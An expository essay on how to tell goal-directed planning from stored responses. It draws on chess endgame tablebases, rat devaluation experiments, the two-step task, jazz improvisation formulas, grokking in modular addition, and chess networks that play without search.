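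To solve the endgame of king and queen against a lone king, a program lists every position and first marks those in which Black is in checkmate. (Chess players label the columns of the board a to h and the rows 1 to 8.) One such position has the black king on b8, the white queen on b7 and the white king on c6. The program then marks every position from which White can reach a marked position in one move. Next it marks the positions in which it is Black's turn and every legal move leads to a position already marked as a win for White. For example, if the black king is on c8, the white king on c6 and the queen on h7, Black can only move to b8 or d8, and White mates on the next move either way. If the white king is on c5 instead and it is White's turn, White wins by moving the king to c6. The program repeats these two steps until they mark nothing new, and the remaining positions are draws.

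Even these three pieces have about 37,000 positions after allowing for symmetry, and each extra piece multiplies the number by roughly sixty. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement on the chess site Lichess, revoof reports that the first complete set for seven pieces covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions. Bojun Guo generated it in five months with a program by Ronald de Man, using two machines, one of which had more than a terabyte of memory. The files compress well because similar positions tend to have similar results. They take up 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position, less than storing a separate yes or no for each one would take. Eight pieces allow about 38 quadrillion positions, and as of 2026 nobody had completed that table.

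In a small endgame, a table can be tested in every position. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) describes such a check for a table that assigns White a move in each position. A program marks the positions where the stored move gives checkmate, then repeatedly marks those where Black has at least one reply to the stored move and every reply leads to a marked position. If the program eventually marks every position, the table always wins. That would establish full counterfactual breadth within the endgame, but it would not show whether a given player read its moves from the table or found the same ones by search.

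Most chess tablebases, however, store values rather than moves, so the player has to turn a value into a move. The program lists its legal moves, looks up the position that each would produce and compares the results. It typically takes the shortest win if it is winning and the longest defense if it is losing. *Chess endgames*, by Bourzutschky, Tamplin and Haworth, accordingly defines an endgame strategy as an algorithm that filters the available moves. The player therefore does a little means-end computation, using the rules of chess to work out what each move would bring about before it retrieves how good that would be. By contrast, *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi* (2016) describes a table for a Chinese board game that also stores the best first move, so a player need only read it out.

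A program that reads stored values can switch to another way of winning if a programmer changes how it compares them. For example, Bourzutschky and colleagues suggest that a program might do better against a fallible opponent by taking a longer route that gives the opponent more chances to go wrong. A table of moves would need new rows for this. Neither kind of table would help a player who wanted to be checkmated, because every stored value was calculated on the assumption that both sides are trying to win.

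Chess engines also combine tables with search. According to revoof, an engine such as Stockfish consults the stored results very often while it searches, to decide which endgames to aim for. It works out a path to an ending and looks up what the ending is worth. (Chess networks that choose a move without any search have no such visible division of labor.)

### When the fifty-move rule counted

The fifty-move rule in chess provides a real version of the goal-change test. Under this rule, a player may claim a draw if each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The widely used tables that Eugene Nalimov's programs produced did not account for this rule and stored the number of moves to checkmate. They listed a position as won even if the winner would need far more than fifty moves to make the next capture or pawn move, although the defender could claim a draw in a tournament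 game.

Bourzutschky and colleagues computed six-piece endgames without pawns, with and without the fifty-move rule, and found that the rule affected 63 of the 135. When two bishops play against two knights, the rule eliminates most of the wins. A table that ignores the rule can give wrong verdicts, and it can also spoil a win that the rule allows. In one position with a queen against two bishops and a knight, the side with the queen can win in time. But a player that always heads for the nearest capture may choose a queen move that leads to a fifty-move draw, because the values it compares don't show that a later stage of the win will take too long.

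In *Nalimov EGTB problem related to DTM?*, a discussion on a chess programming forum, one tester reported that about 50 of 250 hard five-piece wins went unsolved with Nalimov's tables. The developer of the Syzygy tables replied with a list of five kinds of position instead of the usual three. Besides wins, draws and losses, there are "cursed wins", which the fifty-move rule turns into draws, and "blessed losses", which are the same positions from the other side. In another thread, *Cursed win at TCEC*, about a tournament for chess engines, one participant called an automatic referee faulty because it scored cursed wins as wins. Another thought that a forced checkmate should count regardless of the fifty-move rule.

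Programmers repaired the tables by building the fifty-move rule into them. The most direct way is to add the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move to the description of each position. Galen Huntington computed such tables for up to five pieces and published them with Haworth in 2015, giving a separate distance to mate for every value of the count. This is like the tic-tac-toe card, but with about a hundred cards, one for each value. The Syzygy tables take less space. They store the distance to the next capture or pawn move, which resets the count, and their values take the rule into account.

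Bourzutschky and colleagues proposed a third repair that covers every version of the rule. For each position, the table would store the smallest move limit under which the position is still won, and a player could compare that number with the limit in force. This mattered in practice because the world chess federation extended the limit to seventy-five moves for certain endgames in 1988 and restored fifty in 1992. With one more number to guide play toward the next capture or pawn move, the table would support correct play under any limit. It could therefore handle any number of goal changes without extra rows, as long as only the limit changed. They left the computation for the future and described it as a challenge.

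### The argument from origin

In the longest seven-piece ending that revoof describes, the defender can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White forces a winning capture. A program playing White needs only to compare a few stored numbers at each turn, but someone watching it work toward that capture for hundreds of moves might well conclude that it was pursuing a plan. Means-end work does lie behind those moves, but the computer did it offline while building the table, working backward from the end of the game to find the moves that lead there.

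The argument from origin holds that this earlier work explains the apparent purpose. Its best-known version is Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), an essay about consciousness. GLUT stands for "giant lookup table", and GAZP for the "generalized anti-zombie principle". A zombie, in the philosophers' sense, is an imaginary being that behaves like a person but isn't conscious, and a machine like Block's would seem to be one. Yudkowsky asked where the table came from. Almost all tables of that size would produce gibberish, so one that produces sensible essays about consciousness needs explaining.

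If someone computed the table from a description of a human brain, the essays came from the conscious process that the computation ran. The table is then like a cellphone, which transmits talk about consciousness only because somebody is on the other end of the line. If someone generated tables at random and kept one that sounded human, whatever did the choosing explains the essays. Yudkowsky granted that a table drawn by pure chance would not be conscious, since he thought consciousness had to involve more than inputs and outputs.

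In December 2018, a commenter on Shah's essay applied this argument to goals, suggesting that creating the tic-tac-toe table, or even just specifying it, had taken goal-directed behavior. Shah agreed that some goal, specification or desire had picked the table's behavior out of the many possible ones, but replied that it "need not be internal to the AI system" or long-term.

This answer is convincing as far as it goes. A recipe reliably produces a cake because its author wanted one, but the recipe doesn't want anything. Similarly, a table's origin can explain why its moves lead to a win without showing that the table has the goal of winning. The fifty-move failures fit this account, since Nalimov's tables led toward checkmate at any length, as his programs had computed, even when the person using them needed a win that counted under the fifty-move rule.

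The argument fits MENACE less well. Michie wanted the machine to win and chose the rewards accordingly, but neither he nor the machine had to work out which moves lead to a win. Beads accumulated for moves that happened to come before good results. Block's distinction between his machine and a two-way radio also counts against the cellphone comparison, since the program that built a tablebase finished before the game began.

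The view that a system's origin decides whether it has a goal faces a harder problem. A programmer could compute a perfect tic-tac-toe table, and someone else could, against enormous odds, produce an identical table by rolling dice. On this view, only the first table would have a goal, even though both would have the same internal structure and behave the same way. Some philosophers would accept this because they think a thing's purpose can depend on its history, but those who locate goals in behavior or present structure would not.

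The origin of a player's moves helps explain what happens when the goal changes. When programmers needed tables that respected the fifty-move rule, they changed the rule in the program that builds tables and ran it again, because the finished tables could not adapt. A single system may contain both a table and the program that builds it. Suppose the minimax player saves the value of every board it examines. After enough games it will look up every move, just like the table player. If someone then reverses the winning condition and tells the program, it can discard the saved values, search again, and play the reversed game correctly from the first move.

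## Lever-pressing rats and jazz soloists

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food looks purposeful, but the food may only have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. In that case the rat has a lookup table with a single row, and nothing in the row concerns food. An experimenter can't read the rat's table, or tell the rat that the rules have changed, as an examiner could tell a tic-tac-toe player. Psychologists instead try to distinguish goal pursuit from a learned link by outcome devaluation, in which they make the food unappealing to the rat and then watch whether it keeps pressing.

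### Spoiling the pellets

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson first reported the effect in *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. In a separate phase, they let the rats eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several such pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group got pellets and injections at different times, so those rats had no reason to connect the two. Adams and Dickinson then gave the rats the lever again, without any pellets, and recorded how often they pressed. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the comparison group.

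Experimenters withhold food in this test because getting a disgusting pellet after pressing the lever would weaken even a stored response. Without food, pressing has the same result for both groups, and both gradually slow down. The rats that press less must therefore be using what they learned away from the lever.

To press less once a food has lost its value, rats have to combine two facts learned on different occasions, that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is now bad. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) gives the same logic: a change in the food's value should directly affect pressing only if the animal knows what pressing leads to and can judge that result by its present needs. A rat that merely retrieved the response would press as often as before.

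*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers that rules out the possibility that the illness made the rats less active in general. Each lever yields pellets of a different flavor, and the experimenter makes one flavor unappealing. A general loss of energy or appetite would reduce pressing on both levers, so a preference for the lever with the other flavor shows that the rat connects each lever with its own food.

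Outcome devaluation is a goal-change test that lowers the value of an outcome. A rat that passes it does some means-end computation on the spot, though with only one action and one result. The test provides less evidence about means-variability, because a rat with one lever responds by pressing less, not by finding another way to reach a goal.

In *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation* (1982), Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluing the pellets reduced pressing in the test for the first group but made little difference for the second. The rats with more training had more chances to learn that pressing brought pellets, yet they made less use of that knowledge. Psychologists call pressing a habit if it persists after devaluation and a goal-directed action if it declines.

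Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form because a rat loses track of the connection between how much it presses and how much it eats, not because of repetition itself. A well-practiced rat presses at a steady rate, so it rarely experiences pressing less and getting less. If so, an experimenter should be able to produce habits quickly by making that connection weak from the start. Suppose a pellet becomes available about once a minute and the next press collects it. A rat that presses sixty times a minute then gets hardly more food than one that presses ten times. If every tenth press delivers a pellet instead, the faster rat gets six times as much. Dickinson reported that limited training with a weak connection also favored habits, and concluded that "the same activity can be either an action or a habit".

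Later experiments support the view that the number of presses matters less than the conditions. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) describes 44 rats that worked for alcohol on a schedule that tied reward to the number of presses. After 50 sessions, and again after at least 100, they pressed less if they had just drunk alcohol than if they had just drunk sugar water, though individual rats varied a good deal. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017) describes 13 rats whose trials each began when a lever slid into the cage. After one session these rats pressed less for a food they had just filled up on, but at the next test, after six sessions, they no longer did. A stored response can become linked to a clear signal at the start of every trial.

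### Stored values and planning

Researchers in reinforcement learning distinguish two ways of choosing that resemble these two kinds of pressing. In model-free learning, the learner stores a number for each action that sums up how well it has turned out, and adjusts the number after each outcome:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value of the action, r is the reward that followed, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one outcome moves the value. If Q starts at 0, α is 0.5 and three presses in a row each bring a reward of 1, Q rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Q does not record what the reward was. If the pellets then make the rat ill in another setting, Q stays at 0.875 until the rat presses again and finds the pellets less rewarding.

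In model-based learning, the learner stores a model of what leads to what and works out the value of an action when it has to choose. In the simplest case,

Q(press) = P(pellet | press) × V(pellet)

where P is the probability that a press brings a pellet and V is what a pellet is worth now. If nine presses in ten bring a pellet worth 1, pressing is worth 0.9. If illness lowers the pellet's worth to −0.5, pressing is worth −0.45 the next time the rat considers it, although it has not pressed since. As Akam and colleagues explain, planning of this kind uses information efficiently when things change but costs time and computation, while stored values allow quick choices and take a long time to correct.

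A method between these two stores predictions instead of values. For each action, the learner estimates which situations tend to follow, including those several steps ahead, and multiplies these estimates by each situation's current value. The stored estimates are called a successor representation. Suppose a rat has learned that the left corridor leads to a room, and that a door in the room leads to food. Its stored prediction for the left corridor includes the food. If an experimenter spoils the food, the value of turning left falls at once. If the experimenter instead moves the door so that the room leads to an empty closet, and shows the rat only the room, the stored prediction for the corridor still includes the food. A planner that traced the path through the room would adjust to both changes.

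So a rat can pass a devaluation test by using a stored prediction, without working through the steps that lead to the food. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) applies this idea to the brain. Damage to one part of the rat's striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, stops rats from adjusting to devaluation. If a neighboring part is damaged instead, they can still adjust even after overtraining. The paper proposes that both parts might use the same simple learning rule, one on stored predictions and the other on a plain table.

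### The two-step task

A devaluation test measures how an animal chooses only once, and the experimenter has to devalue a food again to repeat the measurement. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task to separate stored values from planning on every trial. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds in a brain scanner. In each round they first chose between two options marked with Tibetan characters, here called A and B. A led to one colored screen, say green, on 70 percent of rounds and to another, say yellow, on the rest, and B had the reverse odds. On either screen the player made a second choice, which might pay money. The chances of payment drifted slowly, so players had to keep learning.

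The two methods respond differently to the rare crossings. Suppose a player chooses A, crosses to yellow and wins. A learner that relies on stored values becomes more likely to choose A again, because A came before the win. A planner that uses the map of the task credits yellow, so it becomes more likely to choose B, the usual way to yellow. After an ordinary round, in which A leads to green, both make the same change.

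The players used both methods. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, which points to stored values, but this effect depended on whether the crossing was rare, which points to planning. Individually, 14 of the 17 players showed the effect of winning, 10 showed the sign of planning, and 7 showed both. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that combined the two methods, the median player gave stored values 61 percent of the weight and planning 39 percent. Researchers had linked activity in the ventral striatum, a lower part of the same region, to model-free learning, but in these scans it also reflected planned values, and more strongly in players whose choices showed more planning.

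One weakness of the task is that planning gives little advantage in it. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) reports simulations in which planning performed no better than stored values. In similar simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won on 55.7 percent of rounds and a stored-value learner on 55.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for random choice. People may plan anyway if the experimenter explains the task, but animals often abandon complicated methods that bring no extra reward.

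### Four rows that look like a plan

Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version of the task in which planning earns more additional reward. A leads to the green screen on 80 percent of rounds, and B leads to the yellow screen on 80 percent. The second screen offers no choice. One screen gives a reward on 80 percent of visits and the other on 20 percent, and these odds swap every 50 rounds. In simulations, the planner now won on 64.9 percent of rounds and the stored-value learner on 59.4 percent.

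The change also made it easier to succeed without planning. In this task, a win on green is good evidence that green is currently the better screen, and A is the usual way to green. A learner that treats the last round's result as a signal, as a rat might treat a light or a tone, can succeed with a four-row table. It chooses A after a win on green or a miss on yellow, and B after a win on yellow or a miss on green. These rows stay correct when the screens swap, so the learner never has to change them. Akam and colleagues call this strategy reward-as-cue.

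To see how closely it can resemble planning, suppose that every stored value starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, and a player chooses A, crosses to yellow and wins. The stored-value learner raises A from 0.5 to 0.75 and chooses A again. The planner raises yellow to 0.75, leaves green at 0.5, and computes

Q(A) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55

Q(B) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70

so it switches to B. The reward-as-cue learner finds the row for a win on yellow, which also says B. If the same calculation is done for each possible result, the next choices are as follows.

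| Result after choosing A | Stored values | Planning | Reward-as-cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, win | A | A | A |
| Green, miss | B | B | B |
| Yellow, win | A | B | B |
| Yellow, miss | B | A | A |

The last two columns are identical, so an experimenter who looked only at how each result affected the next choice would mistake the four-row table for a planner.

A longer record of choices distinguishes the planner from the reward-as-cue learner. Suppose a run of wins has raised the planner's value for green to 0.9, while yellow stands at 0.2, and the player then chooses A, reaches green and misses. The planner lowers green to 0.45. A is now worth 0.40 and B 0.25, so the planner stays with A. The reward-as-cue learner switches to B because its four-row table doesn't record the earlier wins. When Akam and colleagues looked at how choices depended on several past rounds, they found that only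 the latest round affected the reward-as-cue learner, while the influence of past rounds on the planner faded gradually.

A more capable imitator, called the latent-state strategy, removes this difference. It tracks the odds that green is currently the better screen. A win on green is four times as likely if green is the better screen (80 percent against 20), so each win there multiplies the odds by four, and each miss divides them by four. Ignoring a small allowance for the chance that the screens have swapped, two wins on green move the odds from even to 16 to 1, and a miss then lowers them to 4 to 1, so the strategy still favors A. In the simulations it earned about as much as the planner, and its choices looked very similar.

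An agent using the latent-state strategy calculates which of two situations it is in when it acts, then retrieves the action stored for that situation. It never works out what A or B would lead to. Akam and colleagues compare this with a commuter who has learned one route for rush hour and another for quiet times, and who has to judge whether it is rush hour but need not think about the streets. To tell whether varied behavior is computed or retrieved, we therefore have to ask about both the judgment of the situation and the choice of action, since the answers can differ.

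Even a plain stored-value learner could pass for a planner in the simplified task, because of how researchers usually analyze the data. When the learner strongly prefers one option, its choice is usually correct. Correct choices lead more often to a win after a common crossing or a miss after a rare one, and a planner repeats its choice after those results. The learner repeats its choice then too, but only because it already had a strong preference. Akam and colleagues found that adding a term to the analysis for whether each choice was correct removed the false sign of planning. This correction does not expose the reward-as-cue or latent-state strategies.

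Whether these imitations explain published results depends on the subjects and their training. People in the usual version had the task explained to them and played only about 200 rounds, so Akam and colleagues think they probably planned. Animals train for much longer and have more chance to learn the task's regularities. With practice, people may learn them too. After extensive training, doing a demanding second task at the same time no longer impaired people's apparently planned choices, as expected if a stored mapping had replaced planning. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, Akam and colleagues could tell the strategies apart by fitting a model of each to the data, but they warned that this would be harder with the smaller, messier datasets from real subjects.

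They proposed changing the map as well as the payoffs. When A becomes the usual way to yellow, the row "win on green, choose A" is wrong while the change lasts. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) uses a task in which common and rare crossings occasionally trade places, partly to block these habit-like strategies. The task in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) also signals each reversal.

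Reversing the map makes planning harder to imitate, but not impossible. There are now four situations, since either screen may be the better one and the map may be normal or reversed. A learner that could work out which situation it was in would need only one stored action for each. It would choose A if green was better on the normal map or yellow was better on the reversed map, and B otherwise. A signal that announces the reversal makes this easier still. But because the stored actions are harder to learn from experience than they would be without reversals, success is a good reason to believe that a subject is planning, especially early in training.

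### Few habits in people

Adams's finding that long practice produces habits has been hard to repeat in people, but Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported doing so in 2009. In a scanner, 31 participants pressed keys for snacks, some for one day and some for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those trained for three days kept pressing.

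de Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce the effect and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists, practicing each response either twice or 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the shock machine. Responses to the warning for that wrist fell by an average of 74 percent, against 2 percent for the other, and the longer training made no significant difference. An experiment with 72 people and unpleasant noises had a similar result, and so did one with 43 people who pressed keys to win pictures of coins. Two more experiments, with 64 and 51 people, closely followed Tricomi's procedure. In the last, the three-day group made about 11,400 presses in training and the one-day group about 2,100, yet both cut back on the snack they had just eaten.

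People in these experiments sometimes responded for things they no longer wanted, but extra practice did not reliably make them do so more. de Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy adults may form habits and then override them, or that a few days of practice is too short. One diary study they cite found that everyday habits took 66 days to form on average. They also point out that people who plan more in the two-step task adjust better to outcome devaluation. The strength of people's model-free learning is unrelated to how well they adjust, so a high model-free score is a poor measure of habit.

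Eva Pool and Rani Gera led two larger attempts to repeat Tricomi's study, which also found no effect of longer training. Most people in both groups failed to cut back, and Pool and Gera took this to mean that the task produces habits within a day. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Someone who has eaten enough popcorn may still want to win more of it to eat later, or may press because there is nothing else to do. That person is pursuing a goal, though not the one the experimenter had in mind.

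To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and, after training, made one of the two rewards cost the player money. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habit-like pressing than one day, and most students in both groups stopped working for the reward that now lost them money. The students who kept pressing tended to be those for whom the devaluation had worked less well, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found the same link when they reanalyzed data from the two earlier attempts. These results weaken the claim that the task creates habits in a day, though they rest partly on analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

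Another test, which changes how an action affects the chance of a reward instead of what the reward is worth, has also failed to find habits. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three experiments in which pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People who had trained for three days reduced their pressing as much as those who had trained less.

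Habits may show only when people have no time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which participants gave an old, practiced response when they had to answer very quickly, but the same participants answered correctly when they had longer to prepare. This suggests that people can have both a stored response and a computed one, and that the stored one is ready sooner. But *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) reports that, under time pressure, a test that devalued an outcome and a test that changed which response was correct gave conflicting results. The tests used different groups of people, and because they allowed only two responses, a habitual slip was hard to distinguish from a random error.

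The rat experiments provide the clearest cases of the same movement changing from being computed to being retrieved from memory. In people, experimenters usually still find goal-directed behavior after thousands of presses. But people practice some skills for far longer than three days, and stored routines are easier to find in those skills.

### Parker's formulas

A planner can choose a stored sequence of actions as a single unit. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) raises this possibility for the two-step task. Someone might treat "A, then the left option" as one move and, if it won after a rare transition, choose the whole sequence again. That choice would look as if it came from stored values even if planning had selected it. Jazz improvisation is a much richer case of the same kind, and musicologists and psychologists have long disagreed about how much of it players store.

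The evidence for storage comes largely from the alto saxophonist Charlie Parker, who helped create bebop in the 1940s. For his dissertation, *Charlie Parker: Techniques of Improvisation* (1974), Thomas Owens transcribed about 250 of Parker's recorded solos and catalogued the short melodic formulas that recur in them. Parker used the same formulas in many different pieces, changing their rhythm, joining them and moving them to other keys. Owens concluded that improvised performances like Parker's were partly composed in advance.

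In *How Jazz Musicians Improvise: The Central Role of Auditory and Motor Patterns* (2014), Martin Norgaard used a computer to measure the repetition in 48 of Parker's solos. He converted each melody into the intervals between its notes, counted in semitones (the smallest steps on a piano), so that a pattern counts as the same in any key. For example, C, E, G, B, A and F, A, C, E, D both become +4, +3, +4, −2. He found that 82.6 percent of notes began a four-interval pattern that occurred elsewhere in the solos, or 57.6 percent when the rhythm also had to match. The longest repeated pattern had 49 intervals. He took this as evidence that players insert ready-made structures as they improvise.

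Philip Johnson-Laird had argued against this view in an earlier article, also called *How Jazz Musicians Improvise* (2002). Somebody had to invent each formula, he wrote, so a stock of formulas can't fully explain how melodies arise. A player would also need a very large stock to have something suitable for every chord, and would have to find the right formula and join it to the last one at high speed. At 240 beats a minute, a line of eighth notes goes by at eight notes a second. Johnson-Laird thought it would be easier to make up new phrases by applying rules. These rules are tacit, meaning that players follow them without being able to state them, and they cover things like which notes fit a chord and how a line may move between them. Where the rules allow several notes, the player picks one arbitrarily.

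He supported the argument with computer programs that generated jazz lines by such rules. He also pointed out that someone composing a chord sequence can work slowly, revise and write things down, but a soloist can't go back, so the rules for melody have to work with very little memory for intermediate results. In this account, the hard computation for the harmony is mostly done in advance, and the soloist produces the melody while playing.

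The 82.6 percent in Norgaard's count is weaker evidence against this account than it seems, because rules also produce repetition. If a player used only six different steps, all equally often, there would be 6^4, or 1,296, possible patterns of four steps, and each would occur about ten times by chance in 13,000 notes. Real melodies favor some steps over others, which makes chance repetition more frequent. The longer patterns and the matching rhythms are better evidence of storage, since chance would rarely produce a sequence of 49 steps twice. But Johnson-Laird's point about invention shows only that Parker must have made up his formulas at some time, and he could have done so while practicing and then stored them. Most plausibly, players both apply rules and recall stored patterns, in proportions that may vary with the tempo and the player.

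This debate is about where the notes come from, and neither answer settles whether the soloist is pursuing a goal. A player can follow a rule such as "play a note of the chord on the strong beat" without any representation of what the solo should achieve, just as a system can follow the rows of a step table. A memorized formula, by contrast, can be a means to something the player wants. Suppose a saxophonist wants to land on E when the band reaches a C major chord, and knows a formula that ends on F, just above it. If the pianist holds the previous chord for an extra bar, the saxophonist can play another formula first and still reach E on time. If the singer needs a lower key, the saxophonist can move the whole line down. The saxophonist may have memorized each formula note for note and still choose among them by where they lead.

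Interviews suggest that some players do work this way. In *Descriptions of Improvisational Thinking by Artist-Level Jazz Musicians* (2011), Norgaard asked seven professional-level players to explain solos they had just recorded. They described sketching features of a passage before playing it, judging the results as they went, drawing on ideas they already knew, and choosing notes to fit the harmony or the melody. These are recollections of very fast events, and players may not know how they choose, as Johnson-Laird's own theory implies. But the accounts fit the idea that players draw parts from memory and choose among them according to a goal.

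The choice of formula could also be a habit. A player who always produces the same formula over the same chord may have memorized the pairing as well as the notes. A catalogue of recordings can't show whether this has happened, because it contains only what the player did in the circumstances that arose. A bandleader could find out more by asking, just before a solo, for a different final note or for a solo without the player's favorite formula. A player who immediately found another way to the new note would be choosing among stored parts by where they led, while one who kept playing the old formula would resemble Adams's overtrained rats.

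## Networks that play chess and Sokoban without a built-in search

Researchers can read every number inside a neural network, change some of them and see what happens to its choices, whereas psychologists have to infer from behavior how a rat or a saxophonist chooses what to do. Training sets the network's parameters, which then stay fixed. Each input produces new activations, the intermediate results passed from layer to layer to compute the output. A network that acts well in far more situations than its parameters could store can't be a table that lists an action for each whole situation. It may have learned rules of thumb, or it may work out where its actions lead.

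### From memorized sums to an algorithm

A network with room to memorize a table of answers may still learn something else. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so that 100 plus 50 is 37. The main network was a one-layer transformer, the design behind most language models, trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as a network that had memorized them would. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 percent, a kind of delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

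Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is the number of full turns that the dial makes in 113 steps. It stores the angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines the angles for a and b with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. A single dial is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. The main network used five dials with different values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If the five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores about 1.4.

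Part of the evidence for this account comes from experiments that removed parts of the network's output. Five waves, one for each dial, explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers removed any one of the five, the network's errors grew sharply. When they removed everything except the five, its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, fell by 70 percent. There would be no reason to expect this improvement if the description only happened to fit the network.

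The same method showed when the algorithm replaced the memorized answers. Throughout training, Nanda and colleagues tested the network on its training sums with the five waves removed. It improved on this test during the first 1,400 passes, so its answers did not yet depend on the waves. Over the next 8,000 passes it got steadily worse, although it still answered the same sums correctly with the waves in place. It was now calculating answers that it had previously retrieved. The memorized answers disappeared between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, and only then did accuracy on new sums jump. Adams's rats apparently changed in the opposite direction, from a computed response to a stored one.

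Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training. The algorithm needs smaller parameters than the memorized answers do, so the penalty favors it once the network has both. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, their networks never switched. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues later found that some transformers learn a second method for the same sums, which they called "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock". Two networks can therefore have the same policy but different mechanisms, even when neither uses a table.

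### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess if it had learned only the results of another program's search. They took 10 million human games from the site Lichess, with about 530 million different positions, and had the engine Stockfish evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This took the equivalent of about 24 years of computing on a single machine and produced 15.3 billion estimates of how likely a move was to win. They trained transformers to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

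To choose a move, the finished program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without working through any replies. In the terms used for chess endgame tables, Stockfish did the means-end work offline. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, was rated 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, a rating Ruoss and colleagues place at grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including that programs take more advantage of the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

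The network also did well in positions it had not trained on. It fully solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33 percent of the starting positions appeared in its training data. In a test set of ordinary games, the overlap was 14.7 percent, mostly in openings, which many games share.

The network's size makes a plain table even less plausible. The network sorts estimates into 128 bands, so storing one takes seven bits, and storing all 15.3 billion training estimates would take about 107 billion bits. Even at 32 bits each, the network's parameters hold fewer than 9 billion bits. The seven-piece endgame tables alone cover about 1.6 million positions per parameter, and a full game, which starts with 32 pieces, has far more possible positions.

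Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorization can't explain the network's play. Their evidence rules out a list of positions, even one as well compressed as the endgame files, because such a list gives answers only for the positions that went into it. The network also gives good answers for new positions, so it must have learned something general. That could be an approximation of search or a very large number of rules of thumb about things like exposed kings and trapped pieces, and the test results are compatible with both.

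The network sometimes failed to win from winning positions, which suggests that it did not follow a plan from move to move. In training, every position with a forced checkmate counted as a 100 percent win, however long the checkmate would take. The network therefore had no reason to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five, and it could start on one and then switch to another without finishing either. To address this, the researchers had the program consult Stockfish, which does search, whenever the top five moves all scored above 99 percent.

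Networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, play as well or better without outside search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one that found the only drawing move in a position where the defender could set up a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side can't break down. The network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100, choosing each move in a single pass from input to output.

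### Future moves inside Leela

The chess engine Leela normally combines a network with a search program that plays out possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network looks ahead without the search program. The version studied has 109 million parameters and 15 layers. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the activations for a single square.

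Jenner and colleagues needed positions that are hard to judge by rules of thumb, so from 900,000 Lichess puzzles they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller version of Leela did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. They count each side's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both versions and copied the activations for one square from the changed version into the original. Copying those for the third move's destination, h4 in the example, greatly weakened Leela's preference for the right first move.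 In the layer with the strongest effect, the average drop would turn a 50 percent probability into 13 percent. Apart from the first move's destination and the square the researchers had changed, even the most important other square had less than a third of that effect on average, measured in log odds.

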